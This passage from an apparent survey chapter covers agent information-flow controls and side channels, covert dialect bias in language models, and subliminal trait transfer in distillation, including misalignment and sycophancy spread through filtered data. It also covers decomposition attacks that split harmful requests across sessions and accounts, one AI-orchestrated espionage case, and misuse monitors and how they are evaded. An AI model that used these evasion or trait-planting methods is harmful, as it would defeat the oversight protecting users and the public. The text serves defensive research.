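FIDES's guarantee excludes such flows by design. FIDES tracks data that moves directly from one place to another, but an observer may still learn something from the order of the tool calls, their timing or the length of network packets. Costa and colleagues considered noninterference, which would also rule out leaks through the agent's choices, and rejected it as too restrictive. Under noninterference, an agent that had read anything secret could no longer use a tool with publicly visible effects. For example, the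 assistant could not look up a bus timetable on the web after opening Mrs Lind's record.

Garby and colleagues proved a form of noninterference for their own programming language, and a computer has checked the proof. The proof covers every program in the language, including those that a model writes at runtime. It does not cover what an observer learns from whether a program finishes, and it allows exceptions where a program explicitly marks untrusted data as trusted, which a reviewer can find by searching the code.

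Labels on data cannot prevent leaks that come from running a model on shared hardware. *PolicySniff* describes a program that shares a graphics processor with someone else's model. By measuring its own computations, the program can detect which policy state the model is working under, even if the model makes no tool call and the task stays the same.

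## Patterns that inspecting single outputs does not show

Checks on tool calls and data labels judge one item at a time, as does a reviewer who reads one answer, but some patterns exist only across many outputs. A model may suggest slightly worse jobs to people who write in a certain dialect, even though each suggestion is plausible. Ten thousand lists of numbers may carry a preference for owls, though none of them mentions an animal. In both cases, the pattern is a difference between what the model produced and what it would have produced under other conditions, which a reviewer cannot see from the outputs alone.

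### The same statement in two dialects

Sociolinguists study prejudice against dialects with the matched-guise technique, in which people hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers' character. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapts this technique to language models. The study uses 2,019 tweets in African American English, a dialect spoken by many Black Americans, each with a translation into standard American English. One pair, which does not mention race, begins "I be so happy when I wake up" in African American English and "I am so happy when I wake up" in standard American English.

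The test puts a text *t* into a prompt *v(t)*, such as "a person who says *t* tends to be", and measures *P(x | v(t))*, the probability that the model continues with a word *x* such as "lazy". A single probability means little. But the two versions of a tweet have the same meaning, so if "lazy" is consistently more likely after the dialect version, the dialect must be the reason. Comparing tweets with different meanings, which is less controlled but closer to real use, gave similar results.

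"AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect" reports tests of how 12 versions of five language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, describe speakers of African American English. The adjectives that the older models linked most strongly to the dialect included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". The models' associations with the dialect were more negative than Americans' descriptions of African Americans in any of a series of surveys, begun in 1933, in which psychologists asked people to choose adjectives for ethnic groups. When the prompt named African Americans instead of using the dialect, the strongest associations of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were all positive. Tests with Appalachian English and with garbled text suggested that a general dislike of non-standard writing could not explain the results.

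Hofmann and colleagues also gave the models imaginary trials in which the only evidence was a statement by the defendant. The models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English. When the prompt said that the defendant had committed murder, the models chose the death penalty for 27.7% of defendants who used African American English and 22.8% of those who used standard English. No court decides cases on such evidence, so these figures do not predict real verdicts. But the models convicted most defendants in both groups, so no single conviction would look suspicious to someone inspecting judgements one at a time.

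### What preference training changed

Hofmann and colleagues tested whether training on human preferences removes this prejudice by comparing GPT-3, which had not been trained this way, with its successor GPT-3.5, which had. The table shows how favourable each model's strongest associations were, on a scale from −2 to 2.

| Associations | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Overt, with African Americans named in the prompt | 0.22 | 1.05 |
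| Covert, with only the dialect as a cue | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The overt associations improved substantially, while the change in the covert ones was too small to distinguish from chance, so the gap between the two grew from about 1.4 to 2.1 points. The measured strength of covert prejudice rose from 0.153 to 0.187, but the increase was not statistically significant. The comparison therefore doesn't establish Hofmann and colleagues' claim that models trained on human feedback show stronger covert prejudice. It is safer to conclude that the training left covert prejudice roughly unchanged, though even this rests on one pair of models, which may differ in other ways.

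A likely reason is that developers filtered and trained against what they knew to look for. Overt racism is easy to recognise in text, but common preference datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally. Larger models understood African American English better and showed less overt prejudice than smaller ones, but more covert prejudice.

### Passing an explicit test

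Other kinds of bias show the same split. In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) first gave GPT-4 standard bias tests. One of them asks questions that the given facts cannot answer, to see whether a model falls back on a stereotype. In 98% of cases, GPT-4 correctly answered that it lacked the information.

The researchers then adapted the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair words with social groups. Their version asks the model to write one of two group names after each word in a list. The score is

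*bias* = (share of group A's words that fit its stereotype) + (share of group B's words that fit its stereotype) − 1,

which is 1 for a completely stereotyped answer and 0 for a balanced one. In one example, GPT-4 assigned 14 school subjects to "girl" or "boy". Five of the seven subjects it gave to girls were in the arts and humanities, and five of the seven it gave to boys were in science or mathematics. The score is therefore 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.43. In another example, GPT-4 paired all eight positive words with "white" and all eight negative words with "black", for a score of 1.

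Across eight models, the scores showed bias for 19 of 21 stereotypes. The high scores may exaggerate the strength of the bias, because a list with eight pleasant and eight unpleasant words makes a model likely to sort the words into two groups. But sorting alone would not explain why the models assigned the unpleasant words to "black". A model without that association would assign them to each group about equally often, and its average score would be near zero.

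Bai and colleagues also tested decisions by having GPT-4 write short profiles of a Black and a White job candidate, then recommend one for an executive post and the other for a secretarial one. It recommended the White candidate for the executive post more often. The models' decisions were less biased than their word associations, and the models declined to answer in about 20% of these decision tests. Each recommendation was plausible on its own, because each job had to go to one of the two candidates.

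The form of the question also affects how much bias a test finds. Psychologists have found that implicit bias predicts people's choices between two candidates better than their ratings of each one separately. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) applied this idea to the matched-guise test and found more bias when the model compared the two versions directly. A company whose software ranks applicants against each other should therefore not rely on a test that scores them one at a time.

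### Where open prejudice remains

Later research confirms that dialect affects models' judgements but contradicts the idea that bias has moved from explicit mentions of a group to indirect cues such as dialect. Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, found bias in both the adjectives and the decisions of every model they tested. Telling a model that someone spoke a dialect increased the bias more than showing it text in that dialect. *Aligning to What?* (2025) found that every model it tested made unfavourable associations with African Americans even when the prompt named them.

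The German result may be because developers have worked hardest on the groups and phrases that appear in well-known American tests. If so, training reduces open prejudice where someone has tested for it, and speakers of Bavarian get less protection from both open and hidden prejudice. Hofmann and colleagues and Bai and colleagues tested models released by early 2024, so the size of the bias may differ in current models.

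### How many comparisons an audit needs

A hospital could check its assistant for dialect bias by taking real messages from patients, rewriting each in a second dialect, and comparing how urgently the assistant treats the two versions. Smaller differences take more messages to detect. An auditor who used different, unrelated cases for each dialect would need about 810 judgements per dialect to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap like the one between conviction rates of 68.7% and 62.1%, at the usual 5% significance level.

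Matched pairs are more efficient because the two versions differ only in dialect. Suppose 10% of pairs lead to conviction only in the dialect version, and 3.4% only in the standard version. The gap is again 6.6 percentage points, but about 240 pairs would now be enough, because the 86.6% of pairs in which the verdicts agree no longer add noise to the comparison.

The quality of the pairs matters as much as their number. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) extends the test to housing decisions and four varieties of English, two of them Nigerian. A language model wrote the Nigerian versions and two native speakers checked them. The study acknowledges that these sentences reflect what the model learned about the dialects, which may differ from how people use them.

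An auditor also has to decide in advance which feature to vary. A test that varies dialect won't detect a bias against people who mention a disability. Models can infer many personal attributes from ordinary writing, so the list of features worth testing is long.

### A preference carried by numbers

Patterns in training data are harder to find because an auditor may not know what to look for. Developers often train one model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher. This process is called distillation. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found that the student can acquire a trait of the teacher from data that seem to have nothing to do with it, and named the effect subliminal learning. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, summarise the best-known experiment, which works as follows:

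- A system prompt tells the teacher that it loves owls.
- The teacher continues lists of random numbers.
- Software removes any output that refers to the trait.
- The researchers train the student, a copy of the original model without the owl prompt, on the remaining lists.
- They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student chose owls 48 percentage points more often than before training. Preferences also passed from teacher to student through computer code. Cloud and colleagues also trained teachers to misbehave broadly, and these teachers passed the tendency on through written solutions to math problems and through numbers, even after the team removed numbers with negative associations.

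The owl prompt slightly changes which numbers the teacher produces, but these changes need not have any meaningful connection to owls. An example of a meaningful connection would be a model that liked cats writing more nines because cats have nine lives. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) tested whether the signal depends on such connections. They added random noise to a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, and used the altered model as both teacher and student. If the signal depended on meaningful associations, the noise should have weakened it. Instead, the effect became 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in a Llama model. They concluded that accidental connections inside the model play an important part, though they caution that the experiment does not prove this.

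### Why a shared starting point matters

A toy model with two weights, *a* and *b*, shows how unrelated data can carry a preference. Suppose *a* measures the model's liking for owls, its number output is *a* + *b*, and both weights start at 0. The owl prompt or owl training raises the teacher's *a* to 1, so its number output also rises to 1. The student also starts with both weights at 0 and learns only to output 1. Training adjusts both weights equally, so each ends at 0.5. The student now has half the teacher's liking for owls, although its training data contained only the number.

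A student built differently might compute its number output as *b* − *a*. Training it to output 1 would move *b* to 0.5 and *a* to −0.5, which would lower its preference for owls.

Cloud and colleagues proved a more general version for a teacher and student with the same starting weights. Let *d* be a small change in the teacher's weights, and let *J* describe how the model's outputs respond to small changes in each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *Jd*. If the student takes one small training step of size *η* to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by *ηJ*ᵀ*Jd*. The overlap between the two changes is

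*d* · (*ηJ*ᵀ*Jd*) = *η*|*Jd*|² ≥ 0.

A square cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are. If the teacher's change came from a training step that improved it at some task, then to a first approximation the student's step cannot make the student worse at that task. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) derives this second result by following how each update affects the student's predictions.

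The theorem's main limit is that it covers only a single small step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that it gives no guarantee for later steps or for a teacher that has moved far from the starting point. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested what happens over a full training run. They used a small network that classifies handwritten digits and has three spare outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits. The student saw only images of random noise and learned to copy the teacher's three spare outputs.

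The student then classified real digits correctly 55% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing. Its training updates overlapped only slightly with the direction that would improve digit recognition, but the overlap was positive in 78% of steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed this overlap, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student learned to copy the spare outputs as well as before. The weak overlap therefore caused the transfer. A developer searching for a hidden trait could not remove the overlap this way, because doing so requires knowing the trait.

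### Paraphrases that keep their meaning

Number lists are unusual training material, so Gisler and colleagues tested ordinary sentences. They gave GPT-4.1 nano 1,000 sentences to paraphrase, first with a system prompt to love a certain animal and then without one. Another model scored each paraphrase for faithfulness, and the team discarded any that scored 0.95 or less out of 1. They then trained students, also copies of GPT-4.1 nano, on 10,000 of the remaining examples.

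After training on sentences unrelated to animals, the student of a teacher that favored dolphins chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than a student of the neutral teacher. The increase was 11.1 points for eagles but only 2.6 for elephants and 2.1 for wolves. The 3.6-point increase for owls could have been due to chance.

The dolphin-loving teacher then paraphrased insults about dolphins, such as the claim that they are bullies. Its student still chose dolphins 18.1 points more often. For eagles, the increase was 12.8 points with insulting sentences, slightly more than with unrelated ones. The neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same insults produced no significant change, so frequent mentions of dolphins cannot explain the result.

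A second model checked the paraphrases for softened insults and found very few, but no human panel checked them, and subtle differences in meaning may remain. The effect was strong for only two of the five animals. Still, a content filter would have had good reason to pass these sentences, since one that looked for praise of dolphins would have found insults instead.

### How the preference reaches the student

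Researchers disagree about what the student learns. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) attribute most of the effect to a single direction in the model's activations, similar to the refusal direction. They measured the average shift that a prompt to love cats causes in the teacher's activations, and called it a steering vector. Training on the teacher's numbers shifted the student's activations in nearly the same direction. When the team removed the vector from the teacher's activations while the teacher wrote the numbers, the student acquired almost none of the preference.

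This would explain how data with no apparent meaning can transmit a trait. The vector makes the model talk about cats, which filters can remove, but it also changes which numbers the model chooses, in ways specific to that model, and filters don't remove that change. A student that learns to reproduce those choices acquires the vector and, with it, the liking for cats. This would also explain why some traits do not transfer. For four of 16 animals, neither adding the vector to the original model nor training on the numbers made the model choose that animal.

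Hadley and Gultepe found a steering vector only in students whose teacher had been given one directly. Students of prompted teachers acquired the preference without a matching vector. Part of the disagreement with Blank and colleagues may come from measurement, because Hadley and Gultepe compared the students with a vector from prompts such as "Tell me about cats", while Blank and colleagues used the shift caused by the system prompt itself. But measurement cannot explain all of it, because when Hadley and Gultepe trained a steering vector directly on a prompted teacher's numbers, it did not reliably transfer the preference. Blank and colleagues also acknowledge that a single vector does not account for the full effect.

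A more basic objection concerns how researchers train the student. Most of these experiments with open models use LoRA, which saves compute by leaving the original weights alone and training a small addition to them. The rank of the addition determines how complicated a change it can make. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer when they trained all the weights of three models.

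The effect also depended on the system prompt. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, using Qwen's standard system prompt. At the best rank, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the same prompt, but in only 12.9% when tested without a system prompt.

Calling the effect an artifact of LoRA may be too strong, however. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) produced it without LoRA by training only the table that converts tokens into numbers. This worked even in Llama models that had shown almost no transfer with the usual method. A dataset that appears harmless under one training method may therefore pass on its trait under another.

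### Transfer between different models

The theory predicts weak transfer when the teacher and student have different starting points, and most results fit this prediction. Blank and colleagues tested whether a model's steering vector helps it predict another model's numbers. OLMo, an open model, got worse at predicting Qwen's numbers when its steering vector was applied.

In one exception, which Hu and colleagues cite, Draganov and others found that a trait passed between different models when the teacher answered a wide range of questions. Gisler and colleagues note that hints of the trait remained in the teacher's answers despite filtering, so the trait may have passed partly through their meaning.

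Logit-Linear Selection transfers traits between models more reliably, and the teacher generates no text. It starts from existing preference data, in which each item has a chosen and a rejected answer. It measures how much a prompt, such as one to flatter the user, increases the teacher's preference for the chosen answer, and keeps the items with the largest increases. Hu and colleagues used a small OLMo model to select 25,000 of 740,000 items, then trained that model and four unrelated ones on the selection. All five became more sycophantic, or more misaligned when the selection prompt described an evil AI, although the selected items seemed unrelated to either trait.

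### Searching the data for a hidden trait

If people and content filters cannot find the signal, software might still find the examples that carry it. *Training data attribution* estimates how much each example contributed to a given behaviour. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, tested three such methods on three models, with three animals for each.

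The results were inconsistent. For a Qwen model and a preference for dogs, the 10% of tokens that the best method ranked highest had the same effect as the whole dataset. For the same model and a preference for elephants, the ranking was much less informative. When the team ranked whole lists instead of single tokens, the best method showed no detectable effect in three of the nine combinations. Attribution also needs examples of the behaviour, so a developer has to suspect a preference for dogs before searching for its source.

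*Divergence tokens* were a better guide. These are the places where teacher models with different preferences would produce different next tokens. Finding them requires comparing several such teachers, which a developer who buys a dataset is unlikely to have.

Hu and colleagues developed a different approach, called SALVE, which does not require a guess about the trait. It relies on the fact that the prompt which generated a dataset should also be the one that best predicts it:

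- Software replaces the system prompt with 128 adjustable lists of numbers, and tunes them until the model predicts the dataset as well as possible.
- It asks the same model to state this system prompt in plain language.
- The model proposes several versions of each sentence, and the software keeps those that best predict the data.

SALVE identified the right animal in 18 of 20 runs on number lists from teacher models that preferred cats, dogs, eagles or owls. Another method, in which GPT-5.4-mini read examples from the data and proposed prompts, did not identify it in any run. SALVE even identified the animal in data that had not influenced a student model. When the lists were mixed with unrelated ones, SALVE identified the animal whenever enough of the original lists remained to change a student's behaviour.

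SALVE was much less reliable when the teacher's preference came from a steering vector instead of a prompt. On the selected preference data, some runs produced text that clearly named sycophancy or malice, while others produced generic or irrelevant text. A clear result from SALVE is therefore useful evidence of a hidden trait, but an unremarkable one doesn't show that a dataset is safe.

### Testing the source and recording provenance

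Testing the teacher is easier than testing its data. The teacher in the owl experiment would readily answer that it likes owls, so a few questions could reveal a preference that is not visible in thousands of its lists. Gisler and colleagues suggest testing the source model for unwanted traits and recording where each piece of data came from, known as tracking provenance. A useful record would include the model that wrote the data and its system prompt, because the same model would pass a test without the owl prompt. It would also show whether the student and teacher share a starting point, since transfer is most likely when they do.

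These checks work only if the developer has access to the source and asks about the right trait. Testing the student after training adds some protection. Gisler and colleagues asked each model 50 questions, 200 times each, and compared the answers question by question, much as an audit for dialect bias compares matched messages. The test should use the product's system prompt, because the wolf-loving student of Nief and colleagues would have seemed nearly normal without a system prompt.

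Logit-Linear Selection reveals a gap in provenance records. Even if every item in the selected data came from a trustworthy source, the choice of items could still introduce the trait. A record of who wrote the data would not show this, so developers also need to know who selected the data and how.

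## Harm spread over many answers that each look harmless

An auditor can look for dialect bias by comparing matched messages, and a developer can test a dataset's source for unwanted traits. They have less to look for in composition, where the harm comes from what one person can do after collecting enough answers. Each of those answers may be accurate, fair and useful to most of the people who ask for it.

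*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of attacker. A security adversary wants the model to produce a particular forbidden text, and a filter can check each answer for it. An inferential adversary wants to learn something, and may be able to work it out from answers that contain nothing a filter should block.

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes a case OpenAI reported in which people used language models to apply for remote jobs under false identities. They asked for cover letters and help with interview questions, as many honest applicants do. A filter strict enough to stop them would have stopped the honest applicants too.

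### Measuring what an attacker learns

Glukhov and colleagues measure the attacker's knowledge instead of judging the text. Suppose a question has four possible answers, and knowing the correct one is forbidden. Let *p* be the probability that the attacker gives to the correct answer before using the model, and *p′* the probability afterwards. The *impermissible information leakage* is

*p′* log(*p′* / *p*).

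An attacker who starts by guessing has *p* = 0.25. If the model's answers raise this to 0.9, the leakage is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.25), or about 1.15 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). With complete certainty, the leakage would be log 4, or about 1.39 nats.

The factor *p′* at the front gives little weight to rises that leave the probability low. A rise from 0.001 to 0.009 is ninefold, like a rise from 0.1 to 0.9, but the attacker still knows almost nothing. With the factor, the first rise counts as 0.02 nats and the second as 1.98. The measure also ignores permitted conclusions, so the defence does not count as having failed when an attacker becomes certain of a wrong and harmless answer.

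### When limits on single answers add up

A provider could try to keep the average leakage of any single answer below a small limit *ε*. The limit would have to hold for the most revealing question anyone could ask, whatever the attacker already knew. It also could not depend on earlier questions, because each one may arrive in a new conversation. Glukhov and colleagues prove that the leakage from *k* answers is then at most

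*kε* + Σ *I(aⱼ ; a₁, …, aⱼ₋₁ | forbidden answer)*,

where the sum runs from *j* = 2 to *k*. Each term measures how much answer *aⱼ* and the earlier answers reveal about one another to someone who already knows the forbidden answer. If the answers are independent in this sense, the sum is zero and the total is at most *k* times the limit.

The hospital's answers about its wards are not independent. Suppose it has ten wards, each for a different condition, and a visitor doesn't know what Mrs Lind has or which ward treats what. Her ward number alone leaves each condition at a probability of 0.1, and so does a directory of the wards. With both, the visitor knows her condition, a leakage of log 10, or about 2.30 nats. Neither answer leaks anything alone, so both would pass even the strictest limit on single answers, *ε* = 0, and the whole 2.30 nats comes from the sum.

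Glukhov and colleagues suggest that the sum could vanish if all the model's answers follow from a single true value. That would cover repeated hints about the same fact, but not pieces that mean something only in combination, like the ward number and the directory. These are the cases that make composition hard to stop.

### The price of refusing at random

To show how a provider could enforce such a limit, Glukhov and colleagues adapt a method that protects people who answer sensitive surveys. The model gives its normal answer with probability *t* and otherwise returns something uninformative, such as an empty reply. If one normal answer can leak at most *L*, the provider sets

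*t* = *ε* / *L*,

or 1 if *L* is already below the limit.

Suppose the provider will tolerate a total of 0.5 nats over ten independent answers, so *ε* is 0.05. If one answer can leak 0.5 nats, then *t* = 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, and the model may answer only one time in ten. If the same total had to cover a hundred answers, the model could answer only one time in a hundred.

The limit also holds only on average. About 35% of attackers who ask ten questions would get no answer, while about 26% would get two or more and could exceed the budget.

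Honest users who ask the same questions also get one answer in ten, because the method does not depend on who is asking or why. If an empty reply is worthless to them, the service keeps only a tenth of its value for those questions. Glukhov and colleagues prove that more sophisticated methods have a similar trade-off. An honest user can learn at most *ε*, plus whatever someone with the forbidden answer would still not know, plus whatever steers an attacker towards permitted conclusions. A toxicologist and a poisoner want nearly the same information, so protection against the poisoner also withholds much of what the toxicologist needs. A gardener asking about tomatoes should lose very little, provided the service can identify the question as unrelated to the forbidden answer.

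These results depend on assumptions that a real service may not meet. One is that refusals reveal nothing, but an agent that refused to delete real records gave away which ones were real. The provider must also know the most that a single answer could leak, which is hard to establish for a system that will discuss almost anything. Finally, it must limit each attacker to *k* questions, which it can't do if attackers can open new accounts. The theory is therefore more useful for explaining why checks on single answers fall short than for setting a refusal rate.

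Glukhov and colleagues compare this with the history of privacy research, which moved from removing names to differential privacy.

### How much the pieces help

Glukhov and colleagues tested the idea on biology and chemistry questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. A small attacking model questioned a larger Llama model protected by filters. The filters would have blocked every test question if it had been asked directly. With Mistral-7B as the attacker, combining harmless-looking answers scored 0.95 on the leakage measure above for the biology questions, compared with 0.43 for a standard *jailbreak*, a prompt designed to get past a model's safeguards. The filters raised 0.34 flags per attack for the combined answers and 1.15 for the jailbreak. On the chemistry questions, the advantage of combining answers over the jailbreak with the same attacker was small enough to be due to chance.

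In the 2025 study, Brown and colleagues criticised this kind of test because two Claude models answered more than 99.9% of the questions in the same public collection without refusing. An attacker has no reason to piece together an answer that the model will give directly, and splitting these questions up made the results worse. Glukhov and colleagues partly avoided this problem by using only questions that their filter would block.

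For a harder test, Brown and colleagues generated thousands of biology questions and kept 50 that safety-trained models refused and weak models usually got wrong, but that strong models without such safeguards could answer. A weak model without safeguards then tried to answer them with help from a protected one. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Protected model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Combined harmless-looking answers |
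|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1 | 19 | 51 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3 | 47 | 46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15 | 67 | 66 |
| o3 | 31 | 57 | 69 |
| GPT-4o | 42 | 71 | 74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65 | 89 | 82 |
| o3-mini | 78 | 86 | 81 |

GPT-5 resisted jailbreaks best, and combining answers outperformed them by the widest margin on this model. But the rise from 1% to 51% overstates what the attacker gained. GPT-5 scored 1% because it refused, whereas an attacker who guessed among four options would get about 25%, so the improvement over guessing was about 26 percentage points.

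The gain also depends on the attacker's own model. Qwen2.5-72B, a stronger open model, answered 68% of the questions alone and 78% with GPT-5's help. Qwen3-235B answered 73% either way. A protected model therefore helps attackers most when their own models are weak, and open models have become stronger since these tests.

Brown and colleagues also tested how well Llama Guard, an open filter, could recognise the requests. Its AUC, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.60 on the harmless-looking requests and 0.71 on jailbreaks. After training on examples of both, it scored 0.76 and 0.89, so it still had trouble recognising the harmless-looking requests one at a time.

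### An espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, with people intervening mainly to approve important steps.

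The group's software gave Claude separate technical tasks that each looked legitimate in isolation and did not reveal the wider purpose. The software then combined the results across sessions. Anthropic eventually detected the sustained activity, and over the next ten days it banned accounts as it found them and notified affected organisations.

Besides splitting the attack into requests that each looked harmless, the operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms and told Claude that it was helping with defensive tests. Better checks on that claim might have stopped some of the work. Claude's errors also hindered the campaign, since it sometimes reported login details that did not work. Anthropic's report does not specify how the group distributed its activity across identities, as Brown and colleagues pointed out in 2025. The report therefore shows that monitoring accounts can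 expose such a campaign, but not how well it would work against attackers who spread their activity more thinly across accounts.

Other groups have used far more accounts. Lee (2026), in *Inference-Layer Security*, cites an Anthropic disclosure that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect training data from Claude in more than 16 million exchanges. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy honest user could easily reach.

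### Keeping a history for each user

The simplest defence that stores past requests checks a user's most recent ones together. An attacker can defeat it by sending enough ordinary requests that the suspicious ones are no longer among the most recent. In 2025, Brown and colleagues instead kept each user's 30 most suspicious requests, however old they were, and had a language model judge them as a group.

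When Llama-3-70B judged users instead of single requests, the AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86. With the smaller filter trained on such attacks, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the benefit depends on a model that can detect how the requests fit together. Mixing in many harmless requests still raised false alarms considerably.

This defence works only if the provider can connect all of an attacker's requests to one user. If the attacker uses ten accounts, the provider has ten short histories, each of which may look harmless.

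### Looking for related conversations across accounts

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav et al., 2026) tested misuse spread over many accounts. A weaker open model directed GPT-5.2 through difficult security exercises without revealing the overall goal. The weaker model solved none of the exercises alone and 37% to 40% with GPT-5.2's help. A monitor that read one transcript at a time caught this misuse only a fifth as often as it caught earlier kinds of agent misuse.

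Their own monitor looks for related conversations in other accounts:

- An ordinary monitor gives each conversation a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
- Software converts the conversation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and adds it to the closest cluster of earlier conversations. If no cluster is close enough, it starts a new one.
- Each cluster keeps its most suspicious conversations, whichever accounts they came from.
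- If the new conversation scores high, or if enough moderate suspicion has built up in the cluster, a language model reads the related conversations together and decides whether to refuse the request.

Comparing a new conversation with the centre of each cluster is much faster than comparing it with every earlier conversation, because there are far fewer clusters. The full comparison would take too long on a busy service. Only a small share of requests reached the final step, so about 99% of traffic had almost no extra delay.

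The team hid attacks in simulated traffic from coding and web agents. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 81% to 87% of campaigns and refused requests in 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. The ordinary monitor caught 75% and refused requests in 2.7%. With a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 66% and the ordinary one 55% when each affected about 1.5% of harmless conversations.

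In the larger traffic, the new monitor at a more sensitive setting also caught attacks about 30% earlier than the ordinary one. On a measure of the slowest detections, attackers took about 25 harmful steps before the new monitor caught them, compared with 37 for the ordinary monitor. Brown and colleagues report that the new monitor's advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows. The figures above show more clearly that both monitors miss more campaigns when there is more traffic.

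These rates may overstate the protection, because a campaign counts as caught if the monitor refuses any one of its harmful requests, and the attacker could still continue from another account. But the monitor also caught many ordinary jailbreaks during two months of testing by six people who could see how it worked. Jailbreak developers tend to try many versions of an attack, and a cluster collects these even if they come from different accounts. The testers also found ways to spread an attack over several clusters, so the team began comparing each request with more than one cluster.

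The timing of an alarm matters because nobody can take back stolen data. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested whether a monitor's first alarm falls between an agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the attacker's goal. An earlier alarm may interrupt legitimate work, and a later one cannot prevent the harm. The monitors distinguished split-up misuse from harmless work well, with an AUC of 0.95, but all of them were poor at locating the harm. They had all the evidence in a single transcript, and timing an alarm is probably harder when the evidence is spread over several accounts.

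### False alarms when misuse is rare

When harmful conversations are rare, a larger share of these monitors' alarms are false, and the same problem affects classifiers that recognise topics in encrypted traffic. Lee assumes that between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20 requests to a provider are abusive. If 1 in 10,000 conversations were harmful, a monitor with a 1.5% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag nearly 150 harmless conversations for every harmful one that took place.

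A provider may not know how often its detector is wrong. Lee simulated a service's traffic, including the incomplete and mistaken labels that a safety team would have to work with. A detector that scored 0.993 out of 1 against the true labels scored only 0.313 against the team's labels. This suggests that a provider can't rely on its own records to compare two monitors or to show that it treats honest users fairly.

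### Magnet's record of capabilities

A monitor that searches for suspicious messages may discard a harmless-looking one that later turns out to matter. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, propose keeping a record of what each user has obtained, regardless of the reason the user gave. They argue that users can easily fake a stated purpose but will find it harder to disguise a finished piece of work.

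Experts first list the components that each type of attack requires. For every session *j*, a language model reads only the assistant's outputs and produces a row of bits, *vⱼ*, with a 1 for each component that the user obtained. The user's record is

*V* = *v₁* OR *v₂* OR … OR *vₙ*.

Suppose an attack has five components, and three sessions give 10000, 00100 and 10000. The record is then 10100, which covers two of the five components. The record doesn't change if the user repeats a request or has a harmless session. Magnet flags the user when the record covers a chosen share of any attack on the list.

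Isak and Dressman first measured how much attackers gain by using separate sessions. They tested nine models on two harmful projects and counted an attempt as successful if it produced at least half of the required elements. Success averaged 18.7% when they made the whole request at once, 26% over several turns of one conversation, and 37.4% over separate sessions, though two of the nine models showed no meaningful increase. The models also refused less often in separate sessions.

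They then compared three detectors on 336 test cases.

| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Judges each session separately | 96.2% | 44.6% |
| Keeps the 20 most suspicious messages | 94.5% | 72.0% |
| Magnet | about 95% | 75.0% |

The largest improvement came from considering several sessions together, as the last two detectors both do. Magnet's recall is only three percentage points higher than the other detector's. If half of the cases were attacks, that is a difference of about five attacks, which could be chance.

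Magnet did better than the other detector when an attacker flooded the history with copies of one session. With 25 copies, Magnet's recall fell from 73% to 66%, while the other detector's fell from 59% to 43%. Adding harmless sessions made little difference to any of the detectors. This contradicts the claim in the paper's introduction that such sessions weaken the detector that keeps 20 messages.

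The permanent record could cause problems for honest users. A web developer who has built login pages, written email templates and set up servers over three years may have collected most of the components of a phishing attack. Magnet also cannot detect an attack unless someone has already broken it down into components. Isak and Dressman tested it on two kinds of harm, with attackers who kept to one user ID and did not adapt to the detector.

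### When a provider cannot connect the accounts

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers whose accounts the provider cannot connect. Suppose three accounts each ask for one piece of a harmful task. They may belong to one person who will combine the answers, or to three strangers with ordinary reasons for asking. If the requests look the same in both cases, the provider cannot tell the cases apart, however much computation it uses. Reading the model's answers does not help either, because they would also be the same.

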